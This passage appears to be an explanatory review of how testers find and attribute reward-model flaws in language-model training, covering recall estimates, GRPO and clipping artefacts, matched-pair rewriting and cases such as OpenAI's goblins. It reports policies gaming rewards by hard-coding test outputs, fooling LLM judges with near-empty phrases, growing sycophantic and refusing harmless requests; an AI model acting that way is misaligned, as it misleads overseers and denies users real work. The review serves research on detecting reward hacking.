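We cannot tell from ten confirmed flaws how many the search missed. About 17 exist if its recall was 60%, but about 100 exist if it was 10%. The strict tests lower recall, which Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy accepted in order to avoid false positives. The count also depends on what qualifies as one flaw. The candidate flaw about quotations led them to test invented details in general, and the reward model gave those extra score too. These could count as two flaws or as one flaw described at two levels of generality.

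The recall test measured whether the language model that makes the first proposals could name a planted preference for one of three features: opening with a filler such as "Sure", using section headings, or using lists. Random noise was added to the scores. The model could name the feature even when the bonus for it was small compared with the noise. Detection depended more on the share of sampled responses with the feature. It was best when many responses had the feature and many did not, and fell when nearly all or nearly none had it. Reward variance depends on a feature's frequency in the same way.

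Each detection rate comes from only ten trials, so seven successes in ten is compatible with a true rate of about 40% to 89%. The test also covers only the first step of the search and uses features simple enough for a text-matching rule to recognise. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy infer that the full search probably missed no obvious and pervasive biases. That seems reasonable for common features that some responses have and others lack, but the test provides little evidence about rare ones.

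The later rounds can find rare features. Five of the 17 candidates, including triple spaces between words, occurred in 0.0% of the sampled responses. The triple-space candidate began with a typo in a single response about politics, which led the language model to propose spelling errors as a feature. The table shows how that proposal changed over the rounds.

| Round | Proposed feature | Change in reward model's score | Judge prefers response with feature |
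|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the score, so a search that kept only features with a positive effect would have dropped them. This search probably kept them because it also favours features that the LLM judge rates poorly. Reinforcement learning would have no such pressure to keep doubling words before it reached triple spaces.

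Without that typo, the search might never have found the flaw. When Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy tested triple spaces on the other topics, the reward model rewarded them on most of the topics with conversational prompts that asked for plain text. But their list of candidates includes triple spaces for only one topic, so the search apparently missed the same natural flaw on several others.

They also compared searches of one, three and five rounds, each testing 320 proposals. The five-round search looked best, but they ran each version only once, so a lucky find like the typo could easily have affected the result.

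Repeated runs would also give an estimate of the total number of flaws without planting any. If two independent runs find $n_1$ and $n_2$ flaws, with $m$ in common, the total is about $n_1n_2/m$. For instance, if one run finds 10 flaws, another finds 8, and 4 are in both lists, about 20 exist. But two runs that use the same language models are likely to miss the same flaws. Their lists would then overlap more than those of independent runs, and the estimate would be too low.

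### Do planted flaws predict recall on natural ones?

A direct test of error seeding needs natural flaws that someone has already listed. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou et al., 2026) comes close to such a test with SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated environments. The rewards come from simulated regulations, not learned reward models, so the percentages may not carry over. In one environment, a language model plans how a traveller should buy airline tickets. A simulator turns the plan into actions and awards points for the money saved and a successful arrival.

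In 32 environments, the rules are real regulations as they stood before legislators or regulators closed known loopholes. The later amendments serve as the answer key. Another 20 environments contain loopholes planted in realistic institutions, and the last 20 place the same loopholes in fictional worlds.

Liu, Mou and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B and gave each search method 60 attempts per environment. The methods received different feedback. With every method except best-of-n, each loophole the search exploited led to a new rule, or patch, against it.

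| Method | Feedback during the search | Recall, historical | Recall, planted (realistic) | Recall, planted (fictional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | scores update the model; patches in the prompt | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Best-of-n | none | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary prompting | scores select which plans to combine and vary; patches affect the scores | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
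| Iterative prompting | patches in the prompt | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

One plan can exploit several loopholes at once. In the airline environment, one plan combined cheap tickets to a farther city, carry-on luggage and other tricks, and it matched nine of the ten amendments. This is why the first loophole strategy that reinforcement learning found in each environment covered an average of 44% of the historical amendments.

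Reinforcement learning's lead over best-of-n on the historical loopholes combines the effects of learning from scores and being shown patches. Iterative prompting helps separate the two because it also shows the model patches but does not update it. Its recall was 18 points lower than reinforcement learning's. It also did worse than best-of-n, which got no feedback, so showing the model a list of closed loopholes evidently did not help by itself.

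The lead may also be partly due to chance. When Liu, Mou and colleagues varied the training settings in three environments, recall in one ranged from 60% to 100%. Averaging over 32 environments removes much of this variation, but repeated runs would show how much is left. The choice of model mattered about as much as the method. Reinforcement learning with four other models recovered 46% to 52% of the historical amendments, less than best-of-n did with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

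These figures depend on an LLM judge, Gemini-3-flash, which was used to determine whether a plan exploited the loophole that an amendment closed. On a sample of 100 pairs, it agreed with the human verdict on 93. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.86. Two human annotators agreed with each other on only 83% of the pairs, and a third annotator settled the rest. The judge wrongly reported a match three times and missed one four times. False matches may distort recall more, because a single matching plan is enough for an amendment to count as found. A missed match has no effect if the judge detects another plan that exploits the same loophole.

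A tester who knew only the recall on planted loopholes could use it to estimate the number of historical ones. With reinforcement learning, the estimate would be about 18% too high for either planted set ($61.25/52.10\approx1.18$). With best-of-n, it would be 22% too high using the realistic set and 11% too low using the fictional one. Across all four methods, the estimates range from 16% too low to 22% too high. These errors are smaller than the doubts about error seeding might suggest, and smaller than one would expect with only ten planted flaws. But the answer key lists only the loopholes that someone eventually noticed, so the estimates could be much further from the true total.

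Planted loopholes were a worse guide to choosing a method. Reinforcement learning had the highest recall on the historical loopholes but not on either planted set. Best-of-n came last on the realistic set and first on the fictional one, although the underlying loopholes were the same. Liu, Mou and colleagues think that reinforcement learning did relatively better on real regulations because these contain several interacting loopholes, whereas a planted environment has little to find beyond the intended loophole.

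### Separate estimates for common and rare flaws

A tester can plant several groups of flaws and estimate recall for each, rather than rely on a single average. For reward models, it makes sense to group flaws by prior rate, because detection depended strongly on it in the recall test.

Suppose five of the ten planted flaws in the first example have common features and five have rare ones, and the search finds all five common flaws but only one of the rare ones. If eight of the nine natural finds are common and one is rare, the estimate is $8+1/0.2=13$ natural flaws. If six are common and three are rare, it is $6+3/0.2=21$. The pooled estimate would be 15 in both cases. If the search finds none of the planted rare flaws, the formula divides by zero, and the result sets no upper limit on the number of equally rare natural flaws.

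## When does a strange output come from the optimizer instead of the reward model?

A tester can miss a flaw or report one that the reward model doesn't have. Suppose a policy ends 0.1% of its responses with self-praise before training and 20% afterwards. The reward model may give higher scores to self-praise, but the optimizer and the policy can also change the outputs in ways that no shortcut feature explains. To tell these causes apart, the tester needs a control run, which repeats the procedure with one part changed.

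When researchers have planted a flaw, the obvious control is to train without it. Wang, Hao and colleagues, for example, could train against the same judge without the bonus. Nobody knows what to remove when the flaw is natural, so testers have to choose a control based on which other cause they suspect.

### The best of many noisy scores

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies decision makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the decision maker should expect to be disappointed by that amount.

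Best-of-n does the same with more options. If the responses are equally good and their scores have this kind of error, the winners have nothing in common except a lucky error. The winner's score is too high by about 2.5 on average with 100 responses, and by about 3.2 with 1,000.

A reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, so its error on that text doesn't vary. Its errors can still behave like noise across responses if they come from quirks of wording that differ from one response to the next. In that case, the reward model overrates each response the optimizer selects, but these responses share no feature that a tester could find or a policy could learn.

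The inflation shrinks when some responses really are better, because the winner then owes part of its lead to quality. If true reward $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normal, the winner's average error is

$$m_n\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}},$$

where $m_n$ is the average maximum of $n$ standard normal draws. If the true reward varies three times as much as the error, measured by standard deviation, the best of 100 responses is overrated by about 0.8 instead of 2.5. Smith and Winkler found the same tendency for options with fixed values, and it survived a correction of their simulation in 2007.

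A tester who looks for patterns in the winners may find one by chance. Suppose the tester checks the winners from 200 prompts for 100 unrelated features, each of which occurs in 5% of all responses. If the scores have nothing to do with any of these features, each feature should appear in about 10 winners, but there is about a 70% chance that at least one appears in 18 or more.

The control is to pick a response at random from each batch, which amounts to best-of-n with a random reward, and count the same features. The next step is to check any suspicious feature on fresh prompts, where an accidental pattern will disappear. Rescoring the selected responses with a second reward model is less informative, because their scores will drop whether the first model's errors were accidents or it has a real flaw that the second lacks.

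Reinforcement learning averages over many responses, so accidental errors mostly slow it down. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty automatic checkers. If a checker randomly passes a share $\rho^+$ of wrong answers and fails a share $\rho^-$ of correct ones, the average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks by the factor

$$J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-.$$

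In one experiment, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, so that $J$ was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% without the flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although learning should only have slowed at $J=0.4$. Random errors alone can apparently make some models collapse, so a collapsed policy is not proof of an exploit.

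### The length term in GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified the formula for GRPO as a possible cause of responses growing longer during training. A tester who sees this growth is likely to blame the reward model, because length is a familiar shortcut feature. The paper examined the method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose responses grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning. Many researchers had taken that growth as a sign of more advanced reasoning.

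GRPO samples $G$ responses to a prompt and gives response $y_i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

At the first update on a batch, the direction of change is

$$\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The ordinary policy gradient has no division by $|y_i|$.

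Suppose half the answers to a question are correct, so correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. Training divides the advantage by the answer's length, so a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets a weight of −1/100 and one of 400 tokens gets −1/400. The checker gave both a reward of zero, but training pushes the short one down four times as hard. Over many updates, the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

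To test this explanation, Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics questions with GRPO and with the corrected version, Dr. GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward was improving more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented this and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test sets, without a notable loss of accuracy. Responses still lengthened somewhat as the reward rose, so the length term explains only part of the growth.

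Training with a corrected objective is a better control than comparing outputs before and after training, because training changes which answers are wrong. *R$^2$PO* (2026) compares outputs on 100 grade-school mathematics problems before and after 100 steps of GRPO. Wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens on average, while correct ones stayed at 212. The length term would have this effect, but the model may also have learned to solve the easier problems, leaving wrong answers on harder ones that had long answers all along.

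Switching from GRPO to PPO would not be a safe control either. PPO's published formula does not divide by response length, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations they checked do. Random rewards would also fail to expose the problem, because short responses would be strongly reinforced about as often as they were strongly discouraged, so the effect of length would roughly cancel.

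The same control can rule out the optimizer as the cause. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared models trained only on correct responses with models trained only on wrong ones. The length term should make the first group's responses shorter and the second group's longer, which might have explained their difference in performance. The performance trends stayed the same in repeat experiments with the corrected objective.

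Dividing by the standard deviation can also mislead a tester about the size of a flaw. Suppose 16 responses get the same score, except that one earns a bonus for self-praise. Its advantage is $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, whether the bonus is 1 point or 0.01. Self-praise could then spread quickly even if the reward model gives it only a tiny bonus. Other differences in score usually weaken this effect, so it matters most when the scores are otherwise nearly tied.

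### Learning from random rewards

A policy can change in a consistent direction even when the reward contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on randomly assigned rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on whether the answer was correct. With random rewards, $J$ is zero, so on average the model should have learned nothing.

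Shao and colleagues think that training strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning through problems in code. A tester who trained this model against a reward model and saw more code might conclude that the reward model gives code higher scores. But training could have caused the same increase even if the reward model did not.

Their explanation involves clipping, the rule by which PPO and GRPO limit how far several updates on the same batch can move the policy. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the batch. A token with a positive advantage stops being pushed up once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$, and a token with a negative advantage stops being pushed down once $\rho$ falls below $1-\epsilon$.

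With $\epsilon=0.2$, a token that starts with a probability of 0.02 reaches its upper limit at 0.024. Above that, high random rewards no longer raise its probability, but low ones still lower it. A token that starts at 0.9 would have an upper limit of 1.08, which is impossible for a probability, so high rewards can always raise it. Its lower limit is 0.72, below which low rewards no longer reduce it. Both limits therefore affect rare tokens, but only the lower limit affects common ones, so random rewards tend to make common behaviour more common.

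It is unclear how much of the 21.4 points clipping explains. Unlike Qwen, the Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. This could be because the result depends on behavior learned in pretraining, or because Qwen had seen the test problems.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the training data was contaminated with test problems. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also describes the effect as activating memorization shortcuts.

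Part of the gain may come from a low baseline. Researchers usually wrap each question in a template, fixed text that tells the model how to respond. Liu, Chen and colleagues found that untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard template and 69.0% with no template. Removing the template therefore added 18.4 points, almost as much as training with Shao and colleagues' random rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* likewise found that much of the apparent gain only brought the trained model up to the level of the untrained one without a template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baselines reported in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results. They argue that training should at least beat better prompting alone.

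Other results are harder to explain by contamination alone. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards improved a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle but not on other tasks. The paper proposes that such rewards help when a model is already well suited to the task. Gupta and Joshi also describe work that found gains outside the Qwen family and calculated that the clipping bias is too small to explain them. They consider the question open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

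To test whether the optimizer is causing a strange output, a tester can repeat the optimization with the reward model's scores shuffled among the responses to each prompt. Shuffling removes any link between score and content but keeps the same spread of scores. If bold headings rise from 30% to 70% of responses under the real scores and to 55% under shuffled ones, the optimizer can produce most of the rise even when scores are unrelated to content. The other 15 points may not measure the reward model's effect exactly, because the two effects may reinforce each other and both figures can vary between runs.

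A constant reward would be a weaker test because every advantage in GRPO would then be zero, so clipping would have no effect. A constant-reward run can reveal changes caused by other parts of the training set-up, but not the amplification that Shao and colleagues describe.

Repeating the run with a different base model helps show whether an output depends on one model's tendencies. But a change that appears in only one model family may still exploit a real flaw in the reward model, as it did among Khalifa and colleagues' off-the-shelf models.

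### Behaviour that spreads to other tasks

A policy may also learn a behaviour in one setting because it is rewarded there, then repeat it in settings where it isn't rewarded. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained a policy called the Hacker to exploit reward models. When they trained it to game coding tasks, for instance by hard-coding the outputs that visible tests expected, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. The sycophancy test measured whether a model keeps to a correct answer when the user disagrees. Training on sycophancy also raised the rate of gaming on code, from 4.2% to 28.3%.

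Beigi and colleagues say that the code-trained Hacker received no reward for sycophancy. The training tasks did not ask it to hold out against a mistaken user, but the reward model could still have favoured agreeable language in answers to coding questions, such as praise for the user's approach. The reward model in the sycophancy experiments learned from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, a public collection of human preferences. The paper does not state what data the code reward model learned from, so it is unclear whether the two favoured agreement similarly.

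The Hacker also had a second source of reward. Its objective was

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)+\lambda\log a(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $a(x,y)$ is the probability, according to a separate classifier called the Auditor, that a response is genuine and not an exploit. The Auditor learned what genuine responses look like partly from responses that won preference comparisons. If those responses tended to be agreeable, an agreeable tone could have helped the Hacker to pass as genuine.

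The rise could also have come from general damage to the model. A model that has become worse at answering questions may give in to a user because it is less sure of its answer, even if it hasn't learned to please users.

Three checks would help separate these explanations. Scoring matched pairs of coding answers, one more agreeable than the other, would show whether either source of reward favoured agreement. Training on the same coding problems with a reward based on hidden tests would show whether sycophancy also rises when gaming doesn't raise the reward. A run with shuffled rewards would show how much of the rise comes from training on code, regardless of what is rewarded. Beigi and colleagues report none of these checks, so their result shows that sycophancy rose after training on code, but not that gaming caused the rise.

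Khalifa and colleagues' HumanEval results are stronger evidence that the behavior spread from one task to another, because a program that checks number puzzles could not have rewarded hard-coded answers to programming problems. A tester who saw only the HumanEval outputs would look for a flaw in a programming reward instead of in the puzzle checker.

### Failures that were there before training

The simplest control is to run the untrained policy on the same prompts. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* for models that answer questions about images and should refuse risky requests. They trained Qwen3-VL models with several reward formulas and asked a much larger model to judge which responses were hacking, a label that covered needless refusals, stock phrases and generic answers. When the reward ignored the content of the answer,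 the judge labelled 42.6% of the smallest model's responses as hacking after training.

To separate new failures from old ones, Yao and colleagues defined the newly rewarded failure rate,

$$\mathrm{NRFR}=P\big(\text{trained response is hacking}\ \big|\ r(y_{\text{trained}})>r(y_{\text{start}})\big).$$

In several settings, the hacking rate was higher on prompts where the trained policy's response outscored the starting policy's than it was overall. The paper concludes that training actively created failures.

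The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the starting policy's response may have been hacking too. Suppose the starting policy needlessly refuses 40 of 100 prompts, and the trained policy refuses the same 40 in ten fewer words. The reward formula subtracts 0.01 points per word, so all 40 refusals now score higher. If 20 of the other responses also score higher, the newly rewarded failure rate is $40/60\approx67\%$, even though the overall hacking rate is only 40% and training has added no refusals. The measure shows that gains in reward are concentrated on bad responses, but not when the bad behaviour began.

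A more direct measure would be how often the trained policy hacks on prompts where the starting policy did not. Even this needs a baseline if the responses are sampled. For example, a policy that randomly refuses 40% of the time will, on a second attempt, refuse about 40% of the prompts it answered on the first. The tester should therefore sample the starting policy twice and, among prompts where the first sample did not hack, check whether the trained policy hacks more often than the starting policy did in the second sample.

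Chance may also affect another of the study's findings. With a better reward, the 32-billion-parameter model's average score rose by 0.22 points on the judge's ten-point scale, but 26.4% of its responses were worse than the starting policy's. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the average hides harm to individual cases. But two samples from an unchanged policy could also differ in quality, so some of that 26.4% may be due to chance rather than training. The evidence of harm from training is stronger for the content-blind reward, because the smallest model's average score fell by 0.98 points, and random differences between samples should mostly cancel in an average.

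The training algorithm also affected how often hacking occurred. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and far less for anything else. Hacking rates across model sizes were 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. The flaw was the same in both cases, so how often an exploit appears in the outputs is a poor measure of how serious the flaw is.

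A failure that is new after training may still be one that the reward penalizes wherever the tester sees it. Under the content-blind reward, refusing a harmless request costs 1.5 points and answering it earns 1.5. For a risky request, refusing earns 3 points and answering costs 3. The policy doesn't see the label, so it has to judge the risk from the image and the question. If $p$ is the probability that a request is risky, refusing has the higher expected reward when

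$$3p-1.5(1-p)>-3p+1.5(1-p),$$

which means whenever $p$ exceeds one third. The penalty per word lowers the threshold further. If a refusal takes 10 words and an answer takes 100, refusing pays once $p$ exceeds about 23%.

In the training set without ambiguous cases, 36% of the requests were risky, so a policy that could not tell risky requests from harmless ones would get more reward by refusing everything. A tester who tested only harmless requests would find that answers score higher than refusals, and might blame the optimizer for the refusals. To find the cause, the tester could train again with equal rewards and penalties for both kinds of request and no length penalty. Refusing would then give more expected reward only when a request was more likely risky than not.

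## How can an output be traced to a feature the reward model rewards?

A control run with shuffled scores can show that the reward model's scores made self-praise more common, but not that the reward model gives points for self-praise. Responses with self-praise may also be longer or more confident, and the points may come from that. Before a tester can call self-praise a shortcut feature, the evidence has to support three claims:

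- Adding self-praise to a response raises its score when everything else in the response stays the same.
- The score rises on many kinds of prompt, whoever writes the self-praise.
- The true reward does not rise as well.

Using several writers matters because a language model that adds self-praise to responses may also make other changes out of habit, such as always adding an exclamation mark. Checking the true reward also matters because some features that optimization makes common do improve responses. Bold headings, for example, can make a long answer easier to use.

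### Comparing matched pairs

The easiest test is to compare the average scores of responses with and without the feature. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, explain how this can mislead. If the negative reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will seem to penalize negative sentiment, even if it ignores sentiment. They argue that a tester should instead measure the average treatment effect,

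$$\mathrm{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big],$$

where $y_1$ and $y_0$ are versions of the same response that differ only in whether they have the feature.

Datasets seldom contain the same response both with and without the feature, so the tester has to create one of the versions. In matched-pair scoring, a language model rewrites each response to add or remove the feature, and the tester averages the differences in score. This method's weakness is that the rewriter also changes other things. GPT-4o, for example, corrects typos even when told to change nothing else.

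Suppose an optimized response contains both self-praise and triple spaces, and the reward model gives extra points only for the triple spaces. If the rewriter also fixes the spacing while removing the self-praise, the score will fall, and the tester will wrongly conclude that the reward model rewards self-praise.

### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting each response twice. The rewriter removes the feature and then puts it back, and the tester compares the two rewrites instead of comparing either with the original. If the first rewrite tidies the spacing, both compared versions have normal spacing.

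They tested this on film reviews, using a feature that should not matter to a reward model: whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. Here are the scores for two reviews from the version of the test with typos in 30% of the words:

| Original review | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Vowel effect, one rewrite | Vowel effect, two rewrites |
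|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 (no vowel) | −5.6 (vowel) | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos added | −5.2 | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (no vowel) | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0.0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 |

With one rewrite, an initial vowel seems to lower the score by a point on average, but with two, the average effect is −0.05. The whole dataset showed the same pattern. As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

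Double rewriting provably gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and their effect on the score must simply add to the feature's own effect. The first assumption fails if the rewriter adopts a cheerful tone whenever it adds self-praise and drops the tone when it removes self-praise. If the reward model gives 0.3 points for the tone and none for self-praise, double rewriting will still attribute 0.3 points to self-praise.

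A tester can check whether the errors cancel by changing how strongly the feature correlates with something else in the dataset and seeing whether the estimate moves. This would expose a problem like the typos but not the cheerful tone, which comes from the rewriter rather than the dataset. A second rewriter with different habits would be a better test for the tone.

The measured effect of a feature also depends on which responses the tester starts from. Reber and colleagues found that removing a feature from responses that have it can change the score by a very different amount from adding it to responses that lack it. Removal is more relevant to explaining why an optimized output scored well, and addition to predicting whether training will spread the feature. Reber and colleagues caution, however, that it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivity to a feature affects the behaviour of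 a policy trained on it.

On several leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect when measured by double rewriting than by a simple comparison of averages. Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. But the result depends on how GPT-4o lengthens a response, and a policy in training could learn another way of writing at length that gets a higher reward.

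### Testing for a planted keyword

In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) measured a shortcut feature that they had planted themselves. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained "can you", it gave both good answers that often mentioned the keyword "AI" and bad answers that never did. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the fine-tuned model's responses to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst became a preference pair. In 41.21% of pairs, only the preferred response contained the keyword, and in 0.12%, only the rejected one did. A reward model trained on these pairs could have learned to reward quality, the keyword or both.

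To test whether the reward model favors mentions of "AI", they had GPT-4.1-mini write two responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. The two had similar content, but only one mentioned "AI". The average reward was 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 0.61-point lead corresponds to winning about 65% of comparisons. The response with the keyword scored higher in 76.9% of the pairs (95% confidence interval: 74% to 80%), so chance cannot explain the preference.

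The keyword did not make the responses better either. On pairs that differed mainly in the keyword, GPT-4.1, which was used in place of human raters throughout, preferred the version without it 79.4% of the time.

Hahm and colleagues did not rewrite twice, so GPT-4.1-mini could have written better answers whenever it had to include the keyword. But a general difference in quality is unlikely, because they also ran the matched-pair test on four public reward models, and all four preferred the versions without the keyword. It is harder to rule out an effect of GPT-4.1-mini's writing habits. The evidence covers many prompts, but GPT-4.1-mini was the only writer, and it also wrote the examples used to fine-tune the policy. The reward model might be responding partly to something else GPT-4.1-mini does when it works "AI" into an answer, such as adding a sentence about technology.

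A feature can also become more common when the reward model doesn't reward it. When Hahm and colleagues used the four public reward models for best-of-n with the fine-tuned policy, the keyword became more common as $n$ grew, although none of the models gave higher scores to responses with the keyword in the matched pairs. Selecting good answers was enough to increase its frequency, because this policy's good answers were the ones that mentioned "AI". For example, if 20% of a policy's responses are good and only those contain the keyword, a reward model that scores quality alone will select a response with the keyword 97% of the time at $n=16$.

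Shuffling the scores would make this increase disappear, so a tester could easily conclude that the reward model rewards the keyword. The matched pairs prevent that mistake.

Hahm and colleagues also tested how a biased reward model affects a policy that lacks this link between quality and keyword. They trained new reward models on the same preference pairs and used them to train two ordinary policies with PPO. Between the start of training and the checkpoint with the best answers, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses that contained the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4%, while the share for Llama-3.2-3B rose only from 11.0% to 15.0%. In the original policy, PPO had raised it from 19.4% to 100%. The reward model's preference for the keyword can therefore make it more common, but probably explains only part of the increase in the original policy.

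### Filtering proposed explanations

A matched-pair test needs a feature to test. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to propose candidates. The model reads two responses to the same prompt, one of which the reward model scored higher, and suggests features that might explain the difference, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity". Another language model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The paper uses these results to train the first model to make proposals that pass.

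For a public reward model called FsfairX, 35.57% of the explanations GPT-4o proposed passed both tests, compared with 48.44% for the best trained explainer. Because more than half failed at least one test even after training, a plausible explanation of why one response scored higher than another is weak evidence until someone tests it.

Passing on a single pair is also weak evidence, because any change in the right direction counts, however small. An irrelevant edit that moved scores up or down at random would pass each test half the time and both a quarter of the time.

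The edits can also change more than the proposed feature. One prompt asked why cattle can fly, and the proposed feature was answering directly before giving context. To add this, the rewriter put "No—cattle cannot fly" in front of a muddled answer that had mentioned cattle having wings. The score rose from 0.30 to 3.03, but the edit had made the answer more correct as well as more direct. Removing the feature from the better response moved the direct answer to the end and lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75. This edit didn't change the facts, so the 1.3-point drop is a cleaner estimate of the feature's effect than the 2.7-point rise. He et al. present this example as representative of their rewrites, which two LLM judges rated above 9 out of 10 on average for making only the intended change.

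Many features that pass both tests are signs of a good answer, such as giving steps in order. To find possible biases, He and colleagues therefore kept only those from original pairs that the reward model and humans ranked differently. From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they found six candidates, including padding, more formal wording and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty.

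This filter does not show that people dislike the feature itself. A person may have rejected a response for a factual error, even though its statement of uncertainty was useful. Asking people to compare the rewritten pairs, as Hahm and colleagues did with GPT-4.1, would be more informative.

### Near-empty answers

Sometimes the outputs make the attribution much easier. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training a policy with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Given a question, a reference answer and the policy's response, the judge decided whether the response matched the reference. In one run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged. The policy had stopped solving problems and was writing phrases such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently marked as correct.

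Zhao and colleagues then submitted ten near-empty responses, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. Averaged over the responses and question sets, Qwen2.5-72B accepted them 66.8% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4%. GPT-4o's worst result was on grade-school math problems, where it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time.

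This evidence supports all three claims. Each response contains only the phrase, so no other feature of the text could have earned the reward. The effect appears across many questions, and since the phrases are fixed, no rewriter's habits can affect the result. The true reward is zero because none of the responses contains an answer. The experiment shows that judges accept these phrases as whole answers, but it does not test whether adding "Thought process:" to a full but wrong solution makes a judge more likely to accept it.

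### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the feature appeared inside otherwise normal answers. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. A later analysis found that the optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

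The personality's instructions asked for playful language, so they could have caused some of this without training. OpenAI therefore compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI also found that mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt, although the reward applied only with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from outputs with the prompt to outputs without it.

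This is good evidence that the Nerdy reward helped to spread the habit, but weaker evidence that it rewarded the creatures themselves. Outputs compared on the same task share a prompt but can differ in other ways. Those with goblins may have been more playful, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI describes no test in which it replaced the goblin with an equally playful metaphor and scored both versions. If the scores had been equal, the goblins would have been a by-product, like the keyword under Hahm and colleagues' public reward models.

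The pattern held across most datasets, which is evidence that it was not specific to a few prompts. But the outputs all came from OpenAI's training, so the comparison provides little evidence about other writers.

OpenAI does not report a measure of the true reward, and it would be hard to define one. It says that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming, and that the problem was how often goblins appeared. A reward model that scores one response at a time could score each mention correctly and still produce a habit that users find tiresome.

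### How broad is the flaw?

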